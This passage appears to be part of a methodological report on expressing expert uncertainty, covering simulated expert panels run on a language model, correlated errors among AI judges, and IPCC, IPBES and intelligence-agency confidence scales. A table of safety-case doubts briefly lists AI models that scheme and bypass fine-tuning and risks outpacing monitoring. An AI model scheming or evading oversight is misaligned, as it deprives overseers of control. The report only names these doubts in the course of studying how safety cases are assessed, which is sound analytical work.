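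The five simulated experts' estimates were also closer together than those of the nine people. Murray and colleagues say this could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of variety among the roles. The second explanation seems more likely, because the estimates contained some clear errors. The model sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help criminals less, even though that system could do everything the weaker one could. A second round did little to improve the estimates in early experiments, so the researchers used only one round.

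### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues had already tried a full Delphi panel made up entirely of simulated experts, 50 in all, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They wanted probabilities for safety case claims that depend on future events, such as whether executives would take a profitable model offline in an emergency. They assigned the experts 40 roles in turn, such as "Economist - Macroeconomics", so some roles appeared twice.

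They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 1.5. At 0 the answers were too similar, and at 2 they were useless. Each round then worked as follows:

1. Every simulated expert read the question, plus a summary of any earlier round, and gave a probability from 0 to 100%.
2. The program calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 50 answers.
3. If the standard deviation was below 10 percentage points, the program stopped. Otherwise it showed the experts the statistics and each other's answers and started another round, up to a maximum of five.

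The final estimate was an average weighted towards experts whose answers changed less between rounds. Barrett and colleagues see this as a way of favouring stable answers. But it also gives more weight to experts who ignore good arguments, even though the rounds exist so that people can change their minds.

The test of the panel used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All had appeared after 1 December 2023 and already had known answers, while the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is a good result for a panel that lacked months of news the human forecasters had seen. However, good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who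 answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

The simulated experts also tended to disagree more on the questions they got wrong. The p-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If disagreement were unrelated to error, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 5% of the time. The link is plausible, but part of it could come from easy questions. When the answer is obvious, the experts all give probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so they can't disagree much and are unlikely to be wrong.

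Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters, or doubts, raised against a published cyber safety case template. Each estimate is the probability that the doubt is justified. The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times, and the second number is the standard deviation across those runs.

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4% |
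| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% ± 6% |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4% |
| Developers have limited visibility of model enhancements | 62% ± 7% |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5% |

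Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62 and 73%, and a single run could easily have put them in a different order. Some of the statements are also loosely worded. For example, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is true if even one attack could stay secret, so it is unclear what the 69% refers to. Unlike the Metaculus questions, the statements have no known answers to check the panel against.

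GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, now several generations old, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what a current model would get wrong. A newer test, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), supports using such panels for the narrower job of estimating specified quantities from evidence that the organisers supply. Its results still depended heavily on the briefing. The spread within a panel showed where disagreement was largest but not how large it was, and the spread narrowed further when panellists exchanged views between rounds. The first-round spread and the differences between panels that ran on different models were better signs of uncertainty.

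### How many independent experts a panel contains

A panel can agree closely and still be wrong if its members share a mistake. Suppose each of 50 experts estimates a probability, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the panel's average will typically be off by about 1.4 points (10 divided by the square root of 50). Now suppose half the variance in each expert's error comes from a shared source, such as a misleading paper they have all read. Averaging doesn't reduce that shared error, so the panel's average will typically be off by about 7 points, which is no better than the average of two independent experts.

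The general formula for the number of independent experts that a panel is worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of experts and r is the average correlation between their errors. It comes from comparing two averages. If each expert's error has variance v, the average of n correlated experts has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent experts has v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. With n = 50 and r = 0.5, the result is 50/25.5, or about 2. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

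The spread of the answers doesn't reveal this problem. In the example with the shared mistake, the 50 answers would scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of about 7 points. An analyst who assumed independence would divide this by the square root of 50 and conclude that the average was accurate to within about 1 point, when the typical error is 7.

This also affects surveys of people. The intervals that Saeri and colleagues report treat the experts as independent. If the errors of the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities had a correlation of only 0.1, the panel would provide about as much information as nine independent experts. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring it requires questions with known answers.

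*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the answers of nine language model judges with the correct labels on 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one item. The judges were therefore all wrong on about 15% of the 341 items where they were either all right or all wrong.

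*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still did better than any single judge, but adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a model from another family.

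All 50 roles in the panel by Barrett and colleagues were prompts to one model. Barrett and colleagues did not report how correlated the roles' errors were, although their 100 Metaculus questions would have allowed a rough estimate. If the correlation was 0.53, as within the model families in *SynthAVE*, the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent experts. Errors from copies of a single model may well be more correlated than that, and at 0.9 the panel would be equivalent to 1.1. These figures are only illustrations, because forecasting is a different task from labelling, but the panel would resemble 50 separate experts only if the correlation were very low.

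The small variation between the ten repeat runs, 4 to 7 points, shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that 71% is a good estimate. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kilos too high will show nearly the same wrong weight ten times in a row. The difference matters if a developer wants to use such numbers to calculate its confidence in a whole safety case.

Exchanging answers between rounds can make the problem worse, in panels of people as well as models. Experts who read the same summary may learn from it, but they may also pick up the same mistake, and their final answers are no longer independent. Organisers can reduce the damage by publishing the first-round answers next to the final ones, so that readers can see how much the experts agreed before the exchange. Following the IPCC's advice to write views down before a discussion preserves the same information, provided the authors keep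 their notes.

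## How evidence and agreement are combined into one confidence level

IPCC authors rate the evidence and the agreement for a finding separately, but readers of the summary usually see a single confidence level. The IPCC gives authors a grid and some rules for combining the two ratings into that level, but leaves the last step to their judgement.

### The IPCC's grid

Three ratings for evidence and three for agreement make nine possible pairs. Mastrandrea and colleagues arrange these in a grid whose shading darkens towards the top right, where confidence is greatest. The table below has the same layout, but each cell shows what authors should report for that pair. "Level" means one of the five confidence levels, although authors who can quantify their uncertainty may give a probability instead.

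| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Level if possible, otherwise the two terms | Level if possible, otherwise the two terms | Level |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Level if possible, otherwise the two terms |
| Low agreement | The two terms only | No explicit rule | Level if possible, otherwise the two terms |

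The guidance has firm rules for only two combinations of evidence and agreement. Authors always give a confidence level when evidence is robust and agreement is high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they never give one and instead write "limited evidence, low agreement" after the finding. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Harris, 2021), a philosophy thesis on the IPCC's scheme, points out that the guidance has no rule for three of the other combinations. The guidance also doesn't explain why a level would be possible in some "if possible" cases but not others.

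A separate list in the guidance gives authors some help in deciding what to report, based on how much they know about a quantity. If the quantity is ambiguous or can't be measured, they should give the terms for evidence and agreement but no confidence level. For example, a team that can't tell whether drought will drive people out of a region or leave them too poor to move should also describe the conditions under which each would happen. If authors know the direction of a change but not its size, or know the size only to the nearest factor of ten, they should give a confidence level when possible. If they can give a range or a probability, they can also use likelihood terms.

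Authors should report findings with low or very low confidence only in "areas of major concern", and should explain carefully why they included them. This limits the number of weakly supported statements while still allowing a report to cover possible disasters. *Uncertainty* (O'Reilly, 2022) describes how the IPCC's 2007 report left one such possibility, the rapid flow of ice sheets, out of its assessment, apart from a note that it had done so. A coastal engineer would build a very different levee for the high end of the projections than for the middle, and she would have known from even a low-confidence finding that there was something to worry about.

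Under the guidance, authors should also rate causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. A team could have very high confidence that certain ports would flood if an ice sheet collapsed, but low confidence that it will collapse this century. If the team merged the two into one low-confidence finding, port authorities would not learn that the team is almost sure a collapse would flood the ports.

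The guidance has no formula for turning a cell into a confidence level. Its only requirement is that confidence tend to rise with evidence and agreement. Two teams could therefore follow the guidance, both find robust evidence and medium agreement for the same claim, and still report different levels. One might report high confidence because it thinks the doubters are relying on an outdated data set, while the other reports medium confidence because it thinks they have found a real gap.

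### What the traceable account has to explain

The InterAcademy Council recommended traceable accounts, and the IPCC now requires one for every key finding. Besides the standards of evidence and how the team combined its sources, the account may cover the assumptions the finding depends on and the factors that matter most to it.

The other requirements depend on the finding. A team that knows only the direction of a change should explain why it doesn't expect the opposite. A team that can estimate only the order of magnitude should state its assumptions, and if its rating is very sensitive to one of them, it should also rate its confidence in that assumption.

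Mastrandrea and colleagues never explicitly ask authors to explain why they chose one confidence level over the next. A team could describe its evidence and the degree of agreement at length and then write "medium confidence" without explaining the choice. But the two teams above diverged at this step, so a useful account has to include that explanation.

*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) finds that the scheme often leads to statements based on expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. Its co-authors include Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance. The paper recommends that assessors of the measured effects of past policies base their ratings on systematic reviews, which use a stated procedure to find and select studies. *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC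 reports* similarly proposes combining the IPCC's scheme with GRADE, the structured method used in medicine. Either change would make it easier to check how a team judged its studies, but the team would still have to decide how much a dispute among experts should lower the confidence level.

### The biodiversity panel's four boxes

IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, reviews research on nature for governments much as the IPCC does for climate. It also rates evidence and agreement, but reports the name of the box in which a finding falls instead of a separate confidence level.

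| | Little evidence | Much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Established but incomplete | Well established |
| Low agreement | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

According to CSIRO's *IPBES four-box model*, the scheme is a modified version of the one Moss and Schneider wrote for the IPCC in 2000.

The panel used the boxes to rate findings in its assessment of pollinators. It was "well established" that wild bees become much scarcer and less diverse over the first few hundred metres from the edge of a field. The decline of many wild bees and butterflies in north-west Europe and North America was "established but incomplete". It was "unresolved" whether managed honey bees and their escaped descendants had changed which native plants pollinators visit.

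A finding is "inconclusive" when it rests on speculation or very few studies, and "unresolved" when several independent studies reach conflicting conclusions. An IPCC team might report "low confidence" in both cases, but a government that wanted to know more would have to respond differently. Almost any competent study would help with an inconclusive question. If the question is unresolved, researchers first need to find out why the existing results conflict, because another study of the same kind may just add to one side.

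IPBES partly undoes this advantage by advising authors to avoid "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where they can, and to reword findings in terms of what is known. This makes sentences clearer, but a summary written this way will show less disagreement than the chapters it summarizes.

Authors can subdivide the highest confidence level, "well established", and call the best-supported findings "virtually certain". The panel's likelihood scale uses the same phrase for probabilities above 99%. The guide warns readers not to interpret the box names as probabilities, but someone who sees "virtually certain" in a summary may not know which scale it belongs to.

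### A proposal to drop confidence levels

In 2017 Katharine Mach and Michael Mastrandrea, who had both helped write the 2010 guidance, and two colleagues proposed a simpler scheme for the IPCC. As Harris describes it, authors would no longer use confidence levels. They would give a likelihood wherever they could evaluate a probability, taking into account all the evidence and every plausible source of uncertainty. Otherwise, they would describe the state of scientific understanding with a term such as "limited" or "emerging".

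This would spare readers sentences that contain both a confidence level and a likelihood term. A word like "emerging" is also more informative than "medium confidence", since it suggests that the research is young and the answer may change.

Harris thinks the proposal doesn't solve the main problems. The new terms still depend on evidence and agreement, and Mach and her colleagues don't explain what determines either rating. A policymaker who reads that understanding is "emerging", without a probability, also can't tell how much to trust the finding. Harris thinks authors should always give a probability, perhaps with a couple of extra terms to flag evidence that is very limited or hard to evaluate.

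Her criticism of terms without probabilities applies equally to the IPCC's present confidence levels. But the InterAcademy Council found in 2010 that authors had attached probabilities to statements too vague to be wrong. Her alternative would bring back this problem unless authors also stopped writing such statements.

The IPCC kept its 2010 scheme for the Sixth Assessment Report. The report includes a diagram from the 2017 paper, but uses it to illustrate the existing process, according to the IPCC's caption.

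### Two explicit rules

A team that wanted a formula would have to decide whether strong evidence can make up for weak agreement. Suppose the team is assessing the finding that planting woodland upstream lowers flood peaks in the towns below. Researchers have compared river gauge readings in planted and unplanted valleys, measured how fast water soaks into the soil, and run several kinds of flood model. The studies are good and their results match, but about half of hydrologists doubt the finding because most of the studies covered ordinary floods in small valleys. The team rates the evidence as robust and the agreement as low.

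The team could score each rating as 1 for limited or low, 2 for medium, and 3 for robust or high. The woodland finding scores 3 for evidence and 1 for agreement. Taking the lower score gives 1, or low confidence, while taking the average gives 2, or medium confidence. The next table applies both rules to the whole grid. Each row also covers the reverse pair, because both rules treat evidence and agreement alike.

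| Ratings | Lower score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Robust and high | High | High |
| Robust and medium | Medium | Between medium and high |
| Robust and low | Low | Medium |
| Medium and medium | Medium | Medium |
| Medium and low | Low | Between low and medium |
| Limited and low | Low | Low |

The rules give different results whenever the two ratings differ. Taking the lower score assumes that a finding needs both evidence and agreement, and that more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. While hydrologists disagree about woodland, ten more excellent studies would leave the confidence level at low unless they changed some hydrologists' minds. The rule also assumes that the two scales are comparable, so that low agreement is as serious a weakness as limited evidence.

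Averaging lets each step up in evidence make up for one step down in agreement. It also treats the step from limited to medium evidence as equal to the step from medium to robust, though nobody has measured either. With equal weights, the woodland finding scores 2, but if evidence counts three times as much as agreement, it scores 2.5, halfway to high. Because the score depends on the weights, a team could adjust them until it got the level it wanted.

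Using the lower score seems safer for a warning label, because a strength in one score can't hide a serious weakness in the other. But a small group of stubborn critics can keep a finding's confidence level low if the team counts them as enough to make agreement low. IPCC authors could assign either level to the woodland finding under the guidance.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *AI Exposure and AI Resilience*, use the first rule in a framework published in September for assessing software companies. Assessors rate how much pressure AI puts on a company and how well the company could respond, on scales from 1 to 5. Each rating gets a confidence value:

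confidence = the lower of Q and A

Q is the quality of the evidence and A is the agreement among independent assessors, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence is low below 0.5, medium from 0.5 up to 0.75, and high at 0.75 or more. Mandl and colleagues say these cut-offs still need testing. With only one assessor, confidence equals Q and carries a note that nobody has independently confirmed it.

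To get A, they add up how far each rating is from the median, divide by twice the number of assessors, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose three assessors rate how easily a rival could copy a product, and answer 1, 3 and 5. The median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 0 and 2, so A is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. To get Q, they score the evidence on whether it is direct, current, complete, from independent sources, and consistent between those sources. Each property gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and Q is the weighted average of these scores. With equal weights, evidence that fully meets four of the properties and partly meets the fifth has a Q of 0.9.

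The lower value is 0.33, so confidence is low. The average of 0.33 and 0.9 is 0.62, which would have made confidence medium. The two methods differed in the same way in the woodland example.

Mandl and colleagues chose the lower value so that strong evidence could not compensate for poor agreement, or the reverse. But they allow compensation within Q. Evidence that is completely out of date but perfect in every other way still scores 0.8, and if the assessors agree, confidence is high. That is a serious gap in a framework about the effects of AI, which change within months. Mandl and colleagues do record the separate scores, so a careful reader could spot the problem.

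### Whether agreement counts the evidence twice

In a paper also called *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, Wüthrich (2016) questions the corner of the grid that contains the woodland finding. He points out that if scientists base their views on the evidence, low agreement is odd when the evidence is robust. Harris quotes this point and develops it into an objection to the whole grid.

Half the hydrologists doubt the woodland finding because they think results from small valleys and ordinary floods may not carry over to large rivers and extreme floods. If they are right, the evidence for such a general finding was never robust, and the team should have rated it lower. If their doubts are baseless, it is hard to see why they should lower anyone's confidence. Either way, a proper evaluation of the evidence would have been enough to set the confidence level. Harris concludes that only the evidence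 should determine confidence, and that authors should use expert judgement when they evaluate it.

The IPCC already counts consistency as part of the evidence rating, so if agreement meant only that published studies reach the same conclusion, the same fact would affect both ratings. Harris cites the philosophers Rehg and Staley, who found that IPCC authors mostly judge agreement from publications. They noted that a poll would show more directly what a research community thinks, but they knew of none in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report.

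The likelihood ratio makes the objection precise. If specialists agree only because they have all read the same ten papers, someone who has read and understood those papers learns nothing more from their agreement. Given what she already knows, the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the second print of the weld inspector's X-ray.

One reply is that specialists often know things that aren't in the papers. A river engineer may have watched three planting schemes fail without publishing anything about them. Authors can also misread evidence outside their own speciality, and wide disagreement would be a sign that they may have. In both cases, agreement has a likelihood ratio different from 1 even after the authors have read everything. These are good reasons to ask specialists directly, but they do little to justify an agreement rating taken from the same publications as the evidence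 rating.

Another solution is to change what each rating covers. In its four-box diagram, IPBES labels one axis "quantity and quality of the evidence" and leaves out consistency. Many good studies that contradict each other then count as much evidence with low agreement, and "unresolved" is a sensible name for that combination. However, the accompanying text still lists consistency among the things authors should consider about the evidence. The woodland finding also fits the "unresolved" box badly, since the studies agree and only the specialists disagree.

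Harris considers a more extreme division, in which the evidence rating covers only the amount of evidence and the agreement rating covers how far specialists think the evidence supports the finding. She rejects it because authors would then be counting specialists instead of judging the quality of the evidence themselves.

The combination rule also affects whether one study counts twice. Suppose a finding has robust evidence and high agreement (both scored 3) until a new study contradicts it. The evidence is now less consistent, so its rating drops to medium (2), and specialists who read the study become less sure, so agreement drops to medium too. Averaging the two scores counts the study twice, because the average falls to 2, when it would have fallen only to 2.5 if the evidence rating alone had changed. Taking the lower score gives 2 in either case.

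Harris is right about the IPCC's current definitions, because they let the same fact count toward both the evidence and agreement ratings. This overlap would do less harm if authors stated in the traceable account what they knew about agreement apart from the published results.

### One level for several kinds of doubt

A single level also does not show why confidence is low. IPBES distinguishes four sources of low confidence and asks its authors to state in the traceable account which one applies.

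| Source of low confidence | Example | Can people reduce it? | Can they quantify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague words | A finding about "human welfare" that never defines it | Yes | No |
| Unpredictable systems | Effects that depend on the weather or market prices | No | Yes |
| Limits of methods and data | Effects of pesticides on pollinators in the field | Yes | Yes |
| Different views of the world | Whether organic farming is good for nature | Sometimes | No |

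People who care most about wild nature beyond the farm may judge organic farming differently from people who care most about wildlife on it. Authors can clarify a vague finding by defining their words, without new data.

Even if the chapter explains the confidence level, few ministers will look it up, and Mastrandrea and colleagues expect that in most cases authors will present either a level or a quantified measure. Authors could print the pair of ratings next to the level, for example "low confidence (robust evidence, low agreement)". The four extra words would show whether evidence or agreement is lacking. Readers still couldn't tell whether a dispute is about values or facts, so when the difference affects what a government should do, authors need to add a sentence saying which it is.

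O'Reilly cites critics who argue that detailed studies of a single place are difficult or impossible to rate on the IPCC's scales. For example, an anthropologist may spend two years in one village learning why people there refuse to move away from a rising river. Her work is a single study by design, but the IPCC considers evidence most robust when there are several independent lines. O'Reilly adds that findings without a rating tend not to become key findings, even when they would help people adapt.

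### High agreement on limited evidence

A team that counted studies would put both of these hypothetical findings in the cell for limited evidence and high agreement. The first is that a newly filled reservoir, with only one summer of measurements, will lose more water to evaporation in hotter, drier summers. Every hydrologist asked expects this because they understand how water evaporates. The second is that a little-studied fish stock will recover within ten years. Every specialist expects this, but they all took the growth rate from the same old survey, and nobody has checked it since.

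Averaging the two scores gives medium confidence for both the reservoir and the fish, and taking the lower score gives low confidence for both, so neither rule distinguishes them. IPBES would call both "established but incomplete", which sounds right for the reservoir but far too generous for the fish. Harris treats agreement that doesn't come from robust evidence as a cause for concern rather than a reason for more confidence.

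She is right about the fish, but the reservoir example shows that sound theory can produce agreement even when there are few observations. The IPCC counts theory and an understanding of mechanisms as evidence, so a careful team could rate the evidence for the reservoir as medium or better. If every team did this, most findings left in that cell would be like the one about the fish, and Harris's suspicion would usually be justified. Teams that count only field studies will keep putting both kinds of finding in that cell.

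To separate them, a team can ask whether the specialists would still agree if the finding were false. The fish specialists would, since a wrong growth rate would mislead all of them. The hydrologists probably wouldn't, because people have measured evaporation from many other lakes, and some of them would have noticed if the theory were badly wrong.

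## How confidence relates to probability

IPCC authors sometimes attach a probability and a confidence level to the same finding. For example, climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 2013 they rated a value above 6°C "very unlikely" (0 to 10%), with medium confidence. It is not obvious what "medium confidence" adds to the probability, since authors who doubt a probability could seemingly just give a different one.

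### Ranges inside ranges

The IPCC's likelihood ranges are nested, so any probability that counts as "very likely" (90–100%) also counts as "likely" (66–100%). Intelligence agencies use separate ranges. The table compares the IPCC's scale with the one in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203, and with the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

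| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99 to 100% | Almost certain: 95 to 99% | Almost certain: 95 to 100% |
| Very likely: 90 to 100% | Very likely: 80 to 95% | Highly likely: 80 to 90% |
| Likely: 66 to 100% | Likely: 55 to 80% | Likely: 55 to 75% |
| About as likely as not: 33 to 66% | Roughly even chance: 45 to 55% | Realistic possibility: 40 to 50% |
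| Unlikely: 0 to 33% | Unlikely: 20 to 45% | Unlikely: 25 to 35% |
| Very unlikely: 0 to 10% | Very unlikely: 5 to 20% | Highly unlikely: 10 to 20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0 to 1% | Almost no chance: 1 to 5% | Remote chance: 0 to 5% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to both intelligence services but "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. The UK ranges also have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to round it up or down.

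Nested ranges let authors claim less than they believe. A team that writes "likely" may mean only "at least 66%", or it may mean 66 to 90%, since it would have chosen "very likely" for anything higher. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, the philosopher Dethier (2023) finds it unclear whether high confidence in "likely" should be read as high confidence in "likely but not virtually certain".

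Authors can avoid the problem by giving numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a specific range, such as 90 to 95%, or a full probability distribution whenever a team has enough information. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, because the phrase means a probability of about half, and a team that knows nothing about a river has no basis for giving that as its chance of flooding.

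### When authors can give a probability

The IPCC's list for deciding what to report has six criteria, A to F, ordered from the least knowledge to the most. In this table, a team is assessing how a river's yearly flow will change by 2050.

| Criterion | What the team knows | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | It can't tell whether the flow will rise or fall | Evidence and agreement terms only |
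| B | The flow will fall, by an unknown amount | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the two terms |
| C | The fall will be closer to 10% than to 1% or 100% | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the two terms |
| D | The fall will be between 10 and 30% | A probability for that range if possible, otherwise only a confidence level |
| E | There is an 80% chance of a fall of more than 10% | A probability or likelihood term |
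| F | It has a probability for every possible change | The whole distribution, or a set of percentiles |

Under E and F, the team's confidence should be high or very high, but the team doesn't need to state it. So if the report just says that the flow will "likely" fall, readers who know this rule can infer at least high confidence, while others will see only the probability.

The guidance is less clear about lower confidence levels. A strict reading of criterion E rules out "very unlikely" with medium confidence. But elsewhere Mastrandrea and colleagues say only that authors can leave out a level if it is high or very high, which suggests that they can use a lower one if they state it. The climate sensitivity finding is an example of this.

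### Three things a confidence level could add

A confidence level is useful only if it describes something that the probability does not already include. Suppose a team thinks two flood models are equally plausible. One gives a town a 5% chance of a serious flood over the next few decades, and the other gives 25%. The team's overall probability is the average, 15%, which already includes its doubt about which model is right. Treating the confidence level as a second probability and using it to discount the 15% would count that doubt twice.

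Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, distinguish three things that it could describe.

They call the first "reliability of available evidence", meaning how much an estimate depends on evidence about the case at hand rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand. A doctor may tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease because it is rare. Another doctor may say the same after running many tests. Both give a low probability, but only the second doctor's estimate draws on evidence about this patient.

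The "range of reasonable opinion" is the spread of probabilities that informed people could defend. In the flood example, it runs from 5% to 25%. If the two models had given 14% and 16%, the average would still be 15%, but the range would be much narrower.

"Responsiveness to new information" is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further study, given the time and money available. Confidence in this sense is high when the estimate is unlikely to change.

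An estimate can do well in one respect and badly in another. Climate scientists' detailed simulations leave little room for their prior beliefs, but the results still differ substantially between models and data sets. Any estimate of the chance of a global financial crisis within ten years depends heavily on speculation, and experts will disagree about it, but a few more months of research probably wouldn't change it much.

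Friedman and Zeckhauser see the IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement as matching the first two concepts. The IPCC has no rating for the third, so a minister who reads "medium confidence" can't tell whether waiting for more research would help.

### Ranges for each level of confidence

In 2018 Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a precise way to connect confidence levels and probabilities. It builds on the idea of a range of reasonable opinion. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, sets out the procedure using climate sensitivity as the example:

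1. The authors collect the probability distributions that the research supports.
2. They sort these into tiers, from the most plausible to those that the research more or less rules out.
3. They assign a confidence level to the top tier, a higher level to the top two tiers together, and so on.
4. For each level, they report the range from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in that group gives to the outcome.

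In the example from *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, the top tier has two distributions and corresponds to medium confidence. One gives almost no chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C, and the other gives just under 10%. The authors can therefore report with medium confidence that a value above 6°C is "very unlikely". The second tier adds three more distributions. If these give probabilities of 4, 15 and 28%, the range for all five is 0 to 28%, and the authors can also report with high confidence that a value above 6°C is "unlikely".

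These two statements are compatible. The second deserves more confidence because it is vaguer and so allows for more of the distributions that could be right.

The proposal also makes sense of another part of the 2013 report, which gave high confidence to the finding that climate sensitivity was "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C. If that range has a probability of at least 66%, values above 6°C can have a probability of at most 34%. The high-confidence finding therefore implies that such values are roughly "unlikely", while the report called them "very unlikely" with only medium confidence. If each outcome could have only one confidence level, it would be hard to say which level was correct. Under the proposal, both are correct because they apply to different probability ranges.

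A team that follows this procedure can raise its confidence without doing any research, by reporting a wider range. This seems acceptable as long as readers can see that the range is wider.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* makes the more serious objection that Helgeson and his colleagues never say what the distributions represent. They could be estimates of a physical chance, but the spread in estimates of climate sensitivity comes mostly from incomplete knowledge, not from randomness in the climate. They could instead be degrees of belief based on all the evidence, but researchers have rarely produced such distributions, even for climate sensitivity, and have no established method for sorting them by plausibility.

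The sorting greatly affects what authors can report. If the authors in the example moved the distributions that give 15% and 28% down to the third tier, they could report "very unlikely" with high confidence, but they would need to justify that choice in the traceable account.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, who proposed the scheme, have since replied to a published comment that also advised against it. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025), they write that they are not committed to any particular procedure for producing confidence levels, and that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report used a version of this one anyway. This use answers the charge that the procedure is unworkable, but a team still has to decide which distributions belong in the top tier.

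### What the IPCC's probabilities measure

Dethier looked at how IPCC authors calculate their probabilities and found that they use methods whose results mean different things.

In its 2013 report, the IPCC found that greenhouse gases had "likely" warmed the Earth's surface by 0.5 to 1.3°C from 1951 to 2010, based on 90% confidence intervals from two studies. The 90% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true value if it were repeated many times. The climate sensitivity range in the same report came from Bayesian studies, which start with a prior probability for each possible value and update it with data. These studies do give a probability for the value itself, but it depends on the prior, which the IPCC did not choose.

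The next report combined the two kinds of result. Estimates of human-caused warming by 2010–2019 were 0.89 to 1.17°C from a Bayesian study, 0.92 to 1.30°C from a study based on confidence intervals, and 0.94 to 1.22°C from a third study. The IPCC took the smallest range that covered all three, rounded it outwards to a tenth of a degree, and called the result, 0.8 to 1.3°C, "likely".

Dethier concludes that an IPCC probability is a score from 0 to 1 for how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to the best method available to the authors, and not a long-run frequency or anyone's probabilistic confidence. This interpretation fits what the authors did, but it creates a difficulty for a minister who wants to multiply the probability of damage by its cost. Dethier advises extreme care with such calculations. He thinks the difficulty arises mainly because the studies all depend on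 simplifications, so calling their results "probabilities" in a stronger sense wouldn't make them safer to use.

He also suggests when assessment authors should change the probability and when they should lower their confidence. Suppose a study ignores a source of error. If they are fairly sure that accounting for it would weaken support for the finding, they should choose a weaker likelihood term. If they don't know which way it would move the result, they should keep the term and lower the confidence level.

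The IPCC rated its greenhouse gas finding "likely", although the two studies would have justified "very likely", to allow for uncertainties that the studies had left out. This is a good rule, but the IPCC's guidance doesn't include it and chapters differ in what they do. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) noted that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that the distinctions between its scales were unclear.

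### Intelligence agencies keep the two apart

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant either that the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that analysts put the chance at only about 60% but mostly agreed that the claim was probably right. A president deciding whether to go to war might have reacted very differently to these two judgements.

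ICD 203 now requires analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. If they use a confidence level, they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood term, so the IPCC's sentence about climate sensitivity would break the rule. According to NIU (2024), a US National Intelligence University paper based on information up to April 2019, the rule arose after senior officials complained that confidence statements were confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to separate confidence levels from likelihood terms, and his instruction became part of ICD 203 in 2015.

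According to NIU, the confusion continued. Agencies used different criteria for the levels, and many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The rule changes where the confidence level appears, but analysts still have to work out what the level means.

NIU calls it plausible to write that one country will "probably" invade another, with moderate confidence, but nonsensical to write that it "almost certainly" will, with low confidence. Yet in 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, gave President George W. Bush an assessment very similar to the second. Hayden said that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was of course part of a weapons programme. But the CIA could find no other parts, so he had only low confidence in this judgement. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and that he would not strike.

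Hayden's assessment was coherent if "confidence" means the reliability of the evidence, since he was nearly certain because of what he already believed and had little direct evidence. But NIU has a point if "confidence" means the range of reasonable opinion. Suppose an analyst's overall probability is 97%, and she is unsure whether the right figure is 60% or 100%. She can give the 60% figure a weight of at most 7.5%, because any more would pull the average below 97%. Near-certainty therefore leaves little room for a wide range of plausible opinions.

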